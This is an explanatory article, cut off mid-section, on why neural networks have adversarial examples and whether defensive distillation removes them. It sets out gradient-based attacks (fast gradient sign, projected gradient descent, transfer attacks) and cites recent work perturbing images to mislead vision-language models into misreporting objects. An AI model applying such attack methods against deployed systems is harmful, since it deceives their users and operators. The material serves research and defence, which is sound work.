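# Causes of adversarial examples in neural networks and whether distillation removes them

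## What adversarial examples and distillation are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, though a person would still label it correctly. The inputs are usually images, and the models are usually neural networks, which learn to sort inputs into classes by adjusting a large number of weights on labelled data. Distillation trains one neural network on the outputs of another. In 2015, a group of security researchers proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples. Whether such a defence could work depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers have suggested several competing causes.

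Current systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to alter images and mislead commercial vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures), including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Definition and norms

The formal definition comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Let f be a classifier that takes an image x, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label. Pick a label l that differs from the one f gives to x. The task is then to find a change r that solves this problem:

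minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The condition on f requires the classifier to give the chosen wrong label, and the condition on the values keeps x + r a valid image. This attack is targeted because the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

The formula does not include human judgement of the image. It uses a small r as a substitute, on the assumption that tiny changes do not alter what a picture shows. How well this works depends on how one measures size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common measures, all norms, and concede that none matches human perception perfectly. If a grey image of four pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), is changed to (0.20, 0.53, 0.70, 0.86), then r is (0, 0.03, 0, −0.04).

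- The L0 norm is the number of changed coordinates. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean size of the change. Here it is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Here it is 0.04.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank two changes in opposite orders of size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Adding 0.01 to every value gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both. Anyone who claims that a network resists small changes therefore has to specify the norm.

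It must also specify a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attack may make in that norm. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write L∞ budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of ε = 4/255 lets an attack change every value by up to 4, about 1.6% of the full range.

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy's group expected the opposite of what it found. A network that recognises new photographs well ought to give the same answer for two photographs that look identical, and many older methods in computer vision rest on that assumption of smoothness. To test it, Szegedy and colleagues needed to solve the minimisation problem above, which is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. They approximated it by minimising

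c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

again with every pixel value held between 0 and 1. The loss is a number that falls as the network comes closer to answering l. The constant c sets the trade between the two terms: a large c favours a small change, and a small c favours reaching the wrong label. For each value of c an optimisation routine called L-BFGS, which follows the slope of the function downhill, searched for the best r. An outer search then adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the label l.

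The best-known results concern AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The group took images that AlexNet classified correctly and altered them until it labelled every one "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Over 64 examples the average distortion was 0.0065, where distortion means

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n),

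with x the original, x′ the altered image and n the number of pixel values. This is the L2 norm divided by √n, so it gives a typical change per value. On the 0-to-255 scale it comes to less than two levels. The group chose the displayed examples at random and did not pick out successes, and it reported that the search had worked for every sample on every network studied.

The size of adversarial changes alone could not explain their effect. Szegedy's group added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The digits were barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The harmful directions are evidently rare enough for random sampling to miss them, yet an optimiser finds one near almost any image. The group called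 these regions "blind spots".

### Attacks that follow the gradient

L-BFGS is slow, because it solves a whole optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. Training lowers L by changing θ. The attack leaves θ alone and raises L by changing x:

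x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attack keeps only the sign of each number and multiplies it by ε. If the gradient for three pixel values is (0.3, −0.02, 1.1) and ε is 0.01, the attack adds (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient therefore changes by the maximum the L∞ limit allows, in the direction expected to increase the loss.

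This step changed how GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, labeled a photograph when ε was 0.007, about one level of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the larger ε was acceptable because MNIST pixels record little more than ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

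One step goes wrong where the gradient changes direction within the budget. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. Its rule is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and t counts the steps. The symbol Π stands for projection: if a step leaves the allowed region around the original image, Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ budget this means clipping. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. Three upward steps take the pixel to 0.53, and a fourth leaves it there. If the sign of its gradient then flips, the pixel can come back down, which the one-step method does not allow. Mądry's group started each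 run from a random point inside the budget.

Both methods need the gradient, so in their basic form they are white-box attacks, which require access to the model's weights. An attacker without that access can still exploit transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and submits the resulting images to the target. Szegedy's group observed transfer in 2013, even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

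### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training uses the attacks as a source of training data. At each stage of training, the procedure generates adversarial examples against the current version of the model and trains on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow's group gave half the weight in the training loss to ordinary images and half to images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Error on such altered MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general form as two nested problems:

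minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget and the average runs over the data. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is the training. In practice the quality of the inner attack matters a good deal. When the budget was large, networks that Mądry's group trained against the one-step method learned to handle that method's narrow range of examples and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

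The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. Results from Mądry's group on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, show how much this score depends on the attack. The network in the table underwent adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the same budget as every attack.

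| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method, white-box | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

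The lowest accuracy under these attacks, 45.8%, is the closest to the network's real resistance, but it is still only an upper bound because a better attack could lower it. Testing only with examples from the ordinarily trained copy would have given 86.0% and suggested that the weakness had almost gone. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for a network of the same design trained only on ordinary images.

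Robust accuracy has since improved on harder data, but it still falls short of accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists Swin-L, an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, with 79.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, at ε = 4/255. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL at the same ε. In 38% of cases, they made it name an object from a different picture, confirm that this object was there and deny that the real one was.

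### Softmax, temperature and soft labels

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper, with no connection to security. It works on the last stage of a classifier. Before a network gives probabilities, it computes one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a BMW and computes logits of 10, 5 and 0 for three classes. Raising the temperature to 20 shrinks the logits to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 before they are exponentiated, which makes the probabilities far more even.

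| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.3% | 41.9% |
| Garbage truck | 5 | 0.67% | 32.6% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.0045% | 25.4% |

Changing the temperature T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network gives the same answer at every temperature. The probabilities approach equality as T grows without limit, and the largest approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

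The car, the truck and the carrot come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), though the logits here are invented. The most accurate systems were often very large networks, or groups of networks with averaged predictions, and these took too much computation to run for millions of users. Hinton's group wanted to move what such a system had learned into a smaller network. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had done something similar earlier by training the small network to reproduce the large one's logits, whereas Hinton's group used the probabilities.

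The large network is the teacher and the small one is the student. The teacher first learns from the correct labels. Then, with its softmax at a high temperature, it produces a soft label for each training image, which is a full vector of class probabilities. The student trains to match these soft labels with its own softmax at the same temperature, and after training it runs at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues got better results by also training the student on the correct labels, with a small weight on that term of the loss.

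A hard label, by contrast, identifies only one class. A soft label also includes the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers. A BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and that difference reflects how the classes resemble each other. The ranking can also vary between images of the same class. A teacher may give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. At temperature 1, these probabilities are too close to zero to affect the student's training. Softmax at temperature T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 20, for the first image, the 3 becomes about half as probable as the 2 and the 7 about a third as probable, so both are large enough for the student to learn from.

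At very high temperatures, the procedure becomes Caruana's. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If we substitute this approximation into the formula and shift each network's logits so that they average zero, the gradient of the student's loss with respect to its logit zᵢ is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Training therefore moves each student logit towards the teacher's. At lower temperatures, classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability have less influence on the student's training.

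On MNIST, a large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained on hard labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of soft labels, because the network with 146 errors had no protection against over-fitting. Another experiment better isolates the information in the wrong-class probabilities. Hinton's group removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data, then raised the student's bias towards answering "3" by an amount chosen using the test set. The student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Everything it had learned about the shape of a 3 came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher had given to images of other digits.

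### The argument from cause to cure

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned this procedure into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, using a student the same size as its teacher. Carlini and Wagner explain the reasoning behind it. A student that learns to match another network should avoid over-fitting, which means learning accidents of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. If adversarial examples exist because networks are highly non-linear and have blind spots, preventing over-fitting might remove those blind spots. The output of a highly non-linear function can change sharply between training examples, so a network could classify a photograph correctly but get a nearly identical image wrong.

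The argument holds only if adversarial examples come from over-fitting and high non-linearity, and if training on soft labels reduces that over-fitting.

When distillation was proposed as a defence, its premise about the cause of adversarial examples was a common guess with little evidence. In 2014, Goodfellow's group called early explanations of this kind speculative and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

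The premise about soft labels had better support. It holds that a model trained on them should over-fit the data less (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*). Hinton's group had tested something close to this on a speech-recognition network with 85 million weights. Trained with hard labels on 3% of the available recordings, the network over-fitted badly and classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly. With soft labels on the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for a network trained with hard labels on all the data.

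That is a large effect, but the speech teacher had learned from the full set of recordings, so its soft labels passed on information from the 97% that the student never saw. In defensive distillation, the teacher and student learn from the same images, so the teacher has no information from extra images to pass on. The speech experiment also measured accuracy on ordinary recordings, not on ones altered to make the network fail. If over-fitting does not cause adversarial examples, soft labels could improve accuracy on ordinary inputs without removing any adversarial examples.

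## Over-fitting as the cause

A neural network usually has far more adjustable weights than its training data can determine, so many different functions agree with every training label, and training settles on one of them. According to the over-fitting hypothesis, this function is right on the training images and on most new ones, but it also fits accidents of the sample, such as a stray mark that appeared only on 7s. As a result, the network mislabels regions close to ordinary images, and an attack finds those regions.

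If over-fitting causes adversarial examples, regularisation (any method that limits over-fitting) should shrink the regions that a network misclassifies or push them further away. A model too simple to over-fit should also have few such regions. Networks trained on different images should fail on different inputs, because the chance patterns in their training data differ.

### The MNIST tests of 2013

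Szegedy and colleagues published results that bear on all three predictions. They trained several models on MNIST with weight decay, a form of regularisation that adds λ times the sum of the squared weights (divided by the size of the layer) to the training loss. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. Some of the models were linear softmax classifiers, which have no hidden layers and compute each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels. The last column below gives the average distortion that the attack needed to make a model misclassify every training image.

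| Model | λ | Training error | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear softmax | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The strongest weight decay setting more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the model, but the model then misclassified one in five test digits. It was also still far more vulnerable to attacks than to random noise. With random noise of standard deviation 0.3, twice the size of the attack, its error was 22.7%, compared with 21.2% on clean training images.

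The comparison between the linear models and the networks is stronger evidence against over-fitting as the cause. The linear model with weak weight decay had nearly the same error on training and test digits, so it barely over-fitted, while the networks with hidden layers fitted their training data perfectly. Yet the attack needed about the same distortion for both.

Transfer between these models is also evidence against over-fitting as the cause. Adversarial examples made for the linear model with λ = 1 fooled the two networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, while noise of 0.3 fooled them 5% and 4.3% of the time. The linear model could not fit its training set, so it had not memorised accidental details of that set, yet many of its adversarial examples also fooled much larger networks.

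Szegedy's group tested the prediction about different data directly by splitting the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one network on the second, then made adversarial examples from the test digits. The table shows how often examples made for one of the first-half networks fooled the other two networks.

| Test digits | Different shape, same half | Same shape, other half |
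|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, only 5.9% of the examples fooled the network trained on the other half of the data. This test is severe because the attack stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out still classifies the example correctly. Enlarging the same changes to 0.1 raised the figure to 43%, about sixteen times the rate for noise of the same size. The two networks shared no training images, so quirks of one training sample cannot explain that rate.

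The training sample does matter, though. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half of the data, misclassified 98% of the adversarial examples with enlarged perturbations, so some of what an attack exploits seems to be specific to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting", and their results are consistent with overfitting being part of the cause.

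### Noise, weight decay and averaging

Goodfellow and colleagues tried three standard remedies for over-fitting on MNIST. The first was to train on images with random noise as large as the changes made by a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25. The error under that attack was 86.2% when the noise added or subtracted exactly ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when each pixel's change was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Neither is a real improvement on the unprotected network's 89.4%, whereas adversarial training had cut the error to 17.9%. Random noise fails because its effects on a weighted sum of pixels cancel on average, so the training images rarely include changes in the one direction that causes errors.

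Their second remedy was L1 weight decay, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of the attack's ε, left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but did not lower its error on ordinary digits. This is the weakest of the three controls because it does not show whether those smaller coefficients improved resistance to attack.

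The last remedy was to average several networks, which should cancel out the quirks of any single one. Goodfellow's group averaged twelve networks trained with different random starting weights and different orderings of the data. Attacks designed for the whole ensemble succeeded 91.1% of the time, and attacks designed for a single member fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time. Because all twelve networks learned from MNIST, this control rules out accidents of the training run but not accidents of the sample, which the split-data experiment addresses.

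Goodfellow and colleagues also argued against over-fitting by pointing out that different models that misclassify the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label. If each network had over-fitted in its own arbitrary way, there would be no reason for the wrong labels to match.

### Fitting wrong labels

These results count against over-fitting as the general cause. A narrower claim is better supported, that memorising wrong labels makes a network easier to attack. Large networks can fit mislabelled training images perfectly and still do well on new images, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that such networks can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

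The theorem assumes that most of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing a single class. Suppose there are 100 balls with 1% of the images in each, and that 1% of all labels are wrong at random. With 76,000 training images, each ball contains 760 on average, of which 7.6 have wrong labels. The chance that a given ball contains no wrong label is about e^(−7.6), or 1 in 2,000, so there is a 95% chance that every ball contains at least one. A classifier that fits all its training labels gives the wrong answer at each mislabeled point, and every other image in the ball is within one diameter of such a point. An attacker who can move images by that distance can therefore succeed on every image. Accuracy on ordinary images can still be close to perfect, because the wrong regions can be as small as single points.

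The group then tested the idea with an artificial task. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When there was enough noise for the network to tell the images apart and memorise the flipped labels, error under attack rose sharply over a range of flip rates while test error stayed near zero. In the network's internal representations, most adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. Adversarial examples were also much rarer early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but had not yet fitted the wrong ones.

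Adversarial training resists some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, or about 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted every label, whereas an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them random. It still fitted most of the random labels.

It is less clear how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal's group found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but also reported that removing them is not enough to make a network robust. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extended the theorem to any data confined to a bounded region, without assuming that suitable balls exist. Their guarantee requires roughly as many training images as the number of small balls needed to cover the data. For images of MNIST's size at an L∞ budget of 0.2, that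 could be more than 10^784 images, yet the effect is plain in experiments with 50,000. They also proved that no general theorem can do much better, because for some kinds of data a classifier exists that fits a huge number of noisy labels and stays robust. The damage seen in practice must therefore depend on which functions neural networks tend to learn, and not on memorisation alone.

Human labelling errors harm robustness less than random ones do. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on clean labels, whereas random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and few other images are similar enough to be affected by the error. This evidence suggests that wrong labels are a real but small cause of adversarial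 examples in ordinary datasets. In theory, though, the effect can be severe. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies a setting in which the true model is itself robust, and finds that fitting noise still makes the risk under attack grow enormously.

### Robust learning needs more data

A network could also be vulnerable because it has seen too few examples, even if all of them have correct labels. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked this out for a simple case. There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers,

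x = y·θ + noise,

where θ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner averages y·x over its n training examples to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input by the sign of the score w·x.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ is 5. With a single training example, w equals θ plus noise of size 5 in each entry. The score of a new input from the positive class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs.

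An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can shift every coordinate by ε against the sign of the matching entry of w. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries. The entries are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1, so a budget of 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200. This is more than the average score, and the classifier gets over half of its inputs wrong. With four training examples, the noise in w is half as large. The same attack then lowers the score by about 5,400, and the error rate falls below one in 1,000.

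With n examples, the noise in each entry of w has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the number of examples needed to withstand the attack grows in proportion to ε²σ². One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ² is at most a constant times √d. When σ² is at that limit, robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, so the difference widens as the input gets larger.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can avoid the need for more examples. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every algorithm has an error under attack of nearly one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ is so small that none of its entries exceeds ε. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, and nobody who has seen only the training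 data can then tell the classes apart. The argument does not depend on excess capacity, since even a linear classifier fails.

Some kinds of data avoid this problem. If every coordinate is either −1 or +1, as MNIST pixels nearly are, a classifier can first round each coordinate to the nearer value, which undoes any L∞ change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too. In experiments, a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data that networks needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

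On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images fully, even under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Schmidt's group also trained on different amounts of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

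Continuing ordinary training for a long time rarely hurts, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continuing adversarial training can make a network less robust. Their CIFAR-10 network was most robust shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. After that, its error on attacked training images kept falling while its error on attacked test images rose. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table compares each network at its most robust point and at the end of training, with L∞ perturbation limits of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

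| Dataset | Error under attack, best point | Error under attack, end | Ordinary error, best point | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the error under attack rose by six to eight points while the ordinary error fell slightly, so ordinary test accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase.

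The usual remedies worked poorly here as well. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, stopping training early, at a point chosen using 1,000 held-out images, gave an error of 46.9% under attack. Networks trained to the end had higher error, whether they used L1 weight decay (53.0%), the more common squared form (55.2%), cutout, which masks part of each training image (48.8%), or mixup, which blends pairs of training images (49.1%). Rice and colleagues clearly improved on early stopping only when they combined it with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which reduced the error to 40.2%. This agrees with the view that robust learning is limited by a lack of data.

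Contrary to the original hypothesis, wider networks, which have more capacity, were more robust than narrow ones, both at their best point and at the end of training, although they also suffered from robust overfitting.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gave a theoretical reason why larger networks might be more robust. It measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If a classifier's score is +1 at some image, the image must change by an L2 distance of at least 2/L for the score to reach −1. A small L therefore rules out nearby adversarial examples.

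Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of the inputs and p the number of parameters. The law covers functions that fit noisy labels more closely than the inputs alone would allow, so that they must have memorised some of the noise. Up to logarithmic factors, and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise level, any such function has

L ≥ √(nd/p).

A network needs about n parameters to fit n labels, but at that size its Lipschitz constant L must be of order √d, where d is the input dimension. Fitting the labels smoothly, with L of order 1, takes about nd parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, fitting the labels takes about 60,000 parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about 47 million.

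The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian data and many similar distributions, under which the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that the function is near that value is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, the function must be near this rare value on about half of the n examples, which has a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

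Under the over-fitting hypothesis, networks are vulnerable because they have too many parameters for their data. Under the law of robustness, however, a network that memorises noise can be smooth only if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with experiments on MNIST by Mądry's group, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The formula gives between 1 and 10 million, assuming that the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, they estimated that robustness would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robust networks had at most about 1 billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative.

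Bubeck and Sellke proved that the law still applies when a very large, smooth teacher is distilled into a small student. The bound loosens for the student only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the teacher, so a student that fits the noisy labels still needs many parameters of its own to be smooth. Stopping training before the network fits the noise could avoid the bound, and Bubeck and Sellke noted that the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues are consistent with this.

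The law does not fully explain adversarial examples. The Lipschitz constant L measures the network's steepest slope anywhere, so a large L does not show that the network is steep near a typical test image. The law also assumes isoperimetry, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that on the order of n parameters may be enough to fit general data smoothly.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law of robustness from numerical outputs to classifiers, which also need on the order of nd parameters to fit their data and give stable answers. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit that earlier proofs placed on the size of the weights. For networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, L must be at least of order √(n/m),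 up to a logarithm. A smooth fit therefore needs roughly one unit per training example. Each unit puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places cannot cancel, so a smooth function can contain only gentle creases, however large the original weights. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, showed that nearly the same bound holds for data that cluster less strongly than isoperimetry requires.

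### A gap with and without an attack

Over-fitting ordinarily means that a network is more accurate on training data than on test data, with no attacker involved. In modern image classifiers, this gap is small, and adversarial training hardly changes it. Sanyal and colleagues measured an ordinary network's accuracy at 99.98% on unaltered training images and 95.25% on unaltered test images, a gap of 4.73 points. For a network trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 1, the figures were 86.03% and 81.62%, a gap of 4.41 points.

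The gap between training and test accuracy can be ten times as large under attack. After adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack, but fewer than half of its test images. Such a gap can appear only if a network is robust on its training data, and ordinary training does not make it robust. Szegedy's group reduced the accuracy of their MNIST models to zero by altering the training images themselves. Over-fitting under attack therefore helps explain why adversarial training falls short, but it cannot explain why an ordinary network has adversarial examples around images whose labels it has already learned.

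## High non-linearity as the cause

Defensive distillation was based on the hypothesis that high non-linearity, as well as over-fitting, causes adversarial examples. Networks are non-linear by design, and their layers let them give the same label to two photographs of one object from different angles, even though their pixel values differ greatly. According to the hypothesis, the same flexibility can also lead a network to give different labels to two nearly identical photographs.

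### Pockets near every input

Szegedy's group described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" and compared them to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, yet every interval contains a rational number. Adversarial examples might likewise be so rare that a test set almost never includes one, yet lie close to nearly every test image. This would explain why a network can have high test accuracy even though the attack always works, and why random noise does so little harm. The group offered this only as a possible explanation and said it did not know how common adversarial examples are.

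The comparison cannot hold exactly, because a network's logits are continuous functions of its input. If the correct class has the largest logit at some image, it also has the largest logit everywhere within some small distance of that image. For the same reason, each pocket must have some width.

Pockets also require a function that bends sharply. Suppose the correct logit leads by 2 at an image, and in one direction the lead drops below zero at a distance of 0.1 and is back at 2 by 0.2. The lead must fall at an average rate of at least 20 and then rise at least as fast, so its slope changes by at least 40 within a distance of 0.2. A linear function cannot do this, because once its lead has fallen below zero it keeps falling, and every input further along in that direction gets the wrong label too. If pockets explain adversarial examples, a network must have bends like this near almost every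 image.

### How far layers can stretch a change

To see whether AlexNet could change its output so suddenly, Szegedy's group calculated how much each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. For layer k, this is a Lipschitz constant Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for every x and r,

where φₖ is the function that the layer computes. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights W, add a constant and set negative results to zero. Adding a constant does not affect differences, and setting negative values to zero never increases them. The layer's constant is therefore at most the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector.

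These bounds multiply. If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000.

Excluding AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have their own bounds, an input change with an L2 norm of 0.001 could move the final output by up to 793.

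A product this large permits adversarial examples but does not prove that they exist. The network reaches the bound only if each layer's most stretched output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, yet together they leave every input unchanged.

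A small product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds would rule out nearby adversarial examples. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least m and the whole network has Lipschitz constant L, no input change with an L2 norm below m/(√2·L) can alter the label. With m = 10 and AlexNet's bound for L, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for changes with a norm below about 0.000009.

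The calculation is also weak evidence for pockets because it measures how steep a function can be, not how non-linear it is. For example, the linear function 793,000·x has a Lipschitz constant equal to AlexNet's bound.

### The curvature of the loss

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes, so it is a more direct measure of non-linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss around an image x by

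ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)ᵀr + ½ rᵀHr.

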